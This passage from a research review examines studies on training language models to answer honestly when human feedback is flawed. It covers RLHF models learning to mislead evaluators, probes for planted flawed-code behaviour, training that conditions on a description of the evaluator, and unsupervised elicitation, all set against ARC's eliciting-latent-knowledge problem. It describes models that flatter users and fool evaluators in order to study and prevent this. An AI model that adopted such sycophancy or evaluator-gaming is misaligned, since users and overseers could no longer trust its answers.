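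The study also gives a reason not to rely too much on planted falsehoods. One probe almost perfectly detected a model's planted tendency to write flawed programs (AUROC 0.993) but did no better than chance on the errors that followed RLHF.

However, the main result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They describe their evidence as partial, but argue that the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions. Until someone repeats the whole study with corrected code, its figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

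Even if the figures hold up, they do not show what the model would have learned from evaluators who were never fooled in training, because the evaluators in this study rewarded wrong answers that looked right.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Developers who cannot avoid flawed feedback might at least tell the model how that feedback is flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, each training prompt describes whoever will judge the answer. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any the model has had. They hope the model has learned to adapt to the description and knows enough to answer well for an evaluator who cannot be fooled.

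The first experiment used political writing. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,300 responses written from four positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a description of the position in each prompt. They then gave the model new prompts with the description "unbiased", which had not appeared in training.

An automated grader judged 64.8 percent of the resulting pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without descriptions and 49.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so they no longer matched the responses. The original model scored 82.0 percent, though it refused to answer more often. The method therefore prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data. Even-handedness is a matter of judgment, so this task does not meet ARC's clear-question restriction.

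The second experiment asked whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, which is a perfectly clear question. Training rewarded the model partly for agreeing with the user, by an amount *s* that varied between 0.5 and 1.5:

| User's sum | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

*s* appeared in the prompt as a "suggestibility level" between 33 and 100 percent. The researchers set it to 0 percent for the test, describing an evaluator who gives no credit for agreeing with a wrong sum. They trained nine models in each condition.

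| Model | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without levels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled levels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct levels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine models learned to respond to the level, while the other three remained sycophantic, a sharp split that the averages in the last row do not show.

The reward also makes the task easier than the description of the method suggests. The model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong sum than for correcting it only if *s* is above 1, which is half of the training range. In the other half, it already gets more reward for the truth, so the test at 0 percent extends behavior it has had many chances to learn. The researchers also chose which stage of training to keep by testing the model at 17 percent, a level not in the training data, whereas the vault's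 owner could not run such a test for hidden thefts.

Without the levels, the model has no information about which evaluator it faces. Since *s* averages 1, its average reward is the same whether it agrees with wrong sums or corrects them. This is a little like ARC's ambiguity: the reward favors neither honesty nor flattery, and the model kept behaving as it had before training. But here the balance comes from rewards for false answers, whereas in ARC's case it comes from evaluators who are always right.

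The paper discusses the objection that a model may not take the description of an ideal evaluator seriously, and may instead infer from training what its real evaluators are like and continue to answer for them. The paper's response is that a model will probably give the description some weight, though this is uncertain. ARC's reply to contest entries that extrapolated from increasingly careful judgments also applies here. A reporter told that its evaluator is very well informed might imitate a somewhat better viewer, who would still miss a theft that relied on unfamiliar physics.

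### Training without human labels

Developers could also leave human judgment out of the labels altogether. In unsupervised elicitation, a model labels the data itself and then trains on the result. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of labels with the highest score

*U* = α Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labels) − *I*.

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to label *yᵢ* for example *xᵢ* after seeing the other labels, *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, though less often as the search goes on. The idea is that labels are easiest to predict from one another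 when they all follow a single concept the model already has.

This method worked as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematical solutions. It also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 percent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while people were right 60 percent of the time. Models trained on people's guesses, another example of labels with errors, did worse.

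One of the tests, TruthfulQA, comes closer to ARC's question because it asks about common misconceptions, so the truth competes with what many people believe. A consistent set of popular beliefs might also have scored well, but with a 70-billion-parameter model the method found the true answers about as well as training on correct labels did. This is encouraging because no labels marked the misconceptions as false. However, people have written at length about why these beliefs are wrong, and the model's training data probably included some of that writing, whereas no such writing would exist about a theft that no one has noticed.

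The method fails when developers want a concept other than the one that comes most naturally to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked only which of two poems was better, the method did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such results by treating the search as a penalty on complexity, where the model's earlier training determines what counts as simple. It proves that the approach succeeds if the model's expectations approximate the process that generates the data well. ARC's counterexample to such penalties is therefore relevant to the vault again, because a viewer's belief about the diamond might be simpler than the truth to a model trained on human writing.

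### Correct labels and a competing opinion

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on data chosen to be difficult. They trained one method, a probe, on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on much harder questions where it could pick up on something other than the truth.

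In one test, the probe had to recognize which of two solutions to a math problem was correct, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them. The researchers chose that solution at random, so a method that always followed the character would be right half the time. Adding the character's opinion made every method less accurate, most by over 10 percentage points. Changes in style were less distracting. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

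Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method, including the probe, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. Combining methods helped in some tests, but no combination was reliable.

The character test comes closest to ARC's argument of the experiments described here. The probe's training labels were all correct, and the test then introduced an opinion that was often wrong. But the prompt stated the opinion, so the probe did not have to infer what anyone would believe. The character was also not the supervisor, and the probe could lose 10 points and still mostly follow the truth. The result shows that correct labels on easy questions do not guarantee honest answers on harder ones, but it does not show that the probe had become a human simulator.

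Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical problems with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics. Developers who restrict elicitation to clear questions would therefore have to exclude borderline cases themselves, since they could not use these methods' confidence to identify them.

A more direct test of ARC's argument would train a model only on TruthfulQA-style questions where popular belief is correct, then test it on questions where popular belief is wrong. None of the studies above does this, and ordinary training on TruthfulQA does not either, because it includes misconceptions labeled as false. A model that had learned to report popular belief would get nearly all of the test questions wrong, while one that did not know the answers would score near chance.
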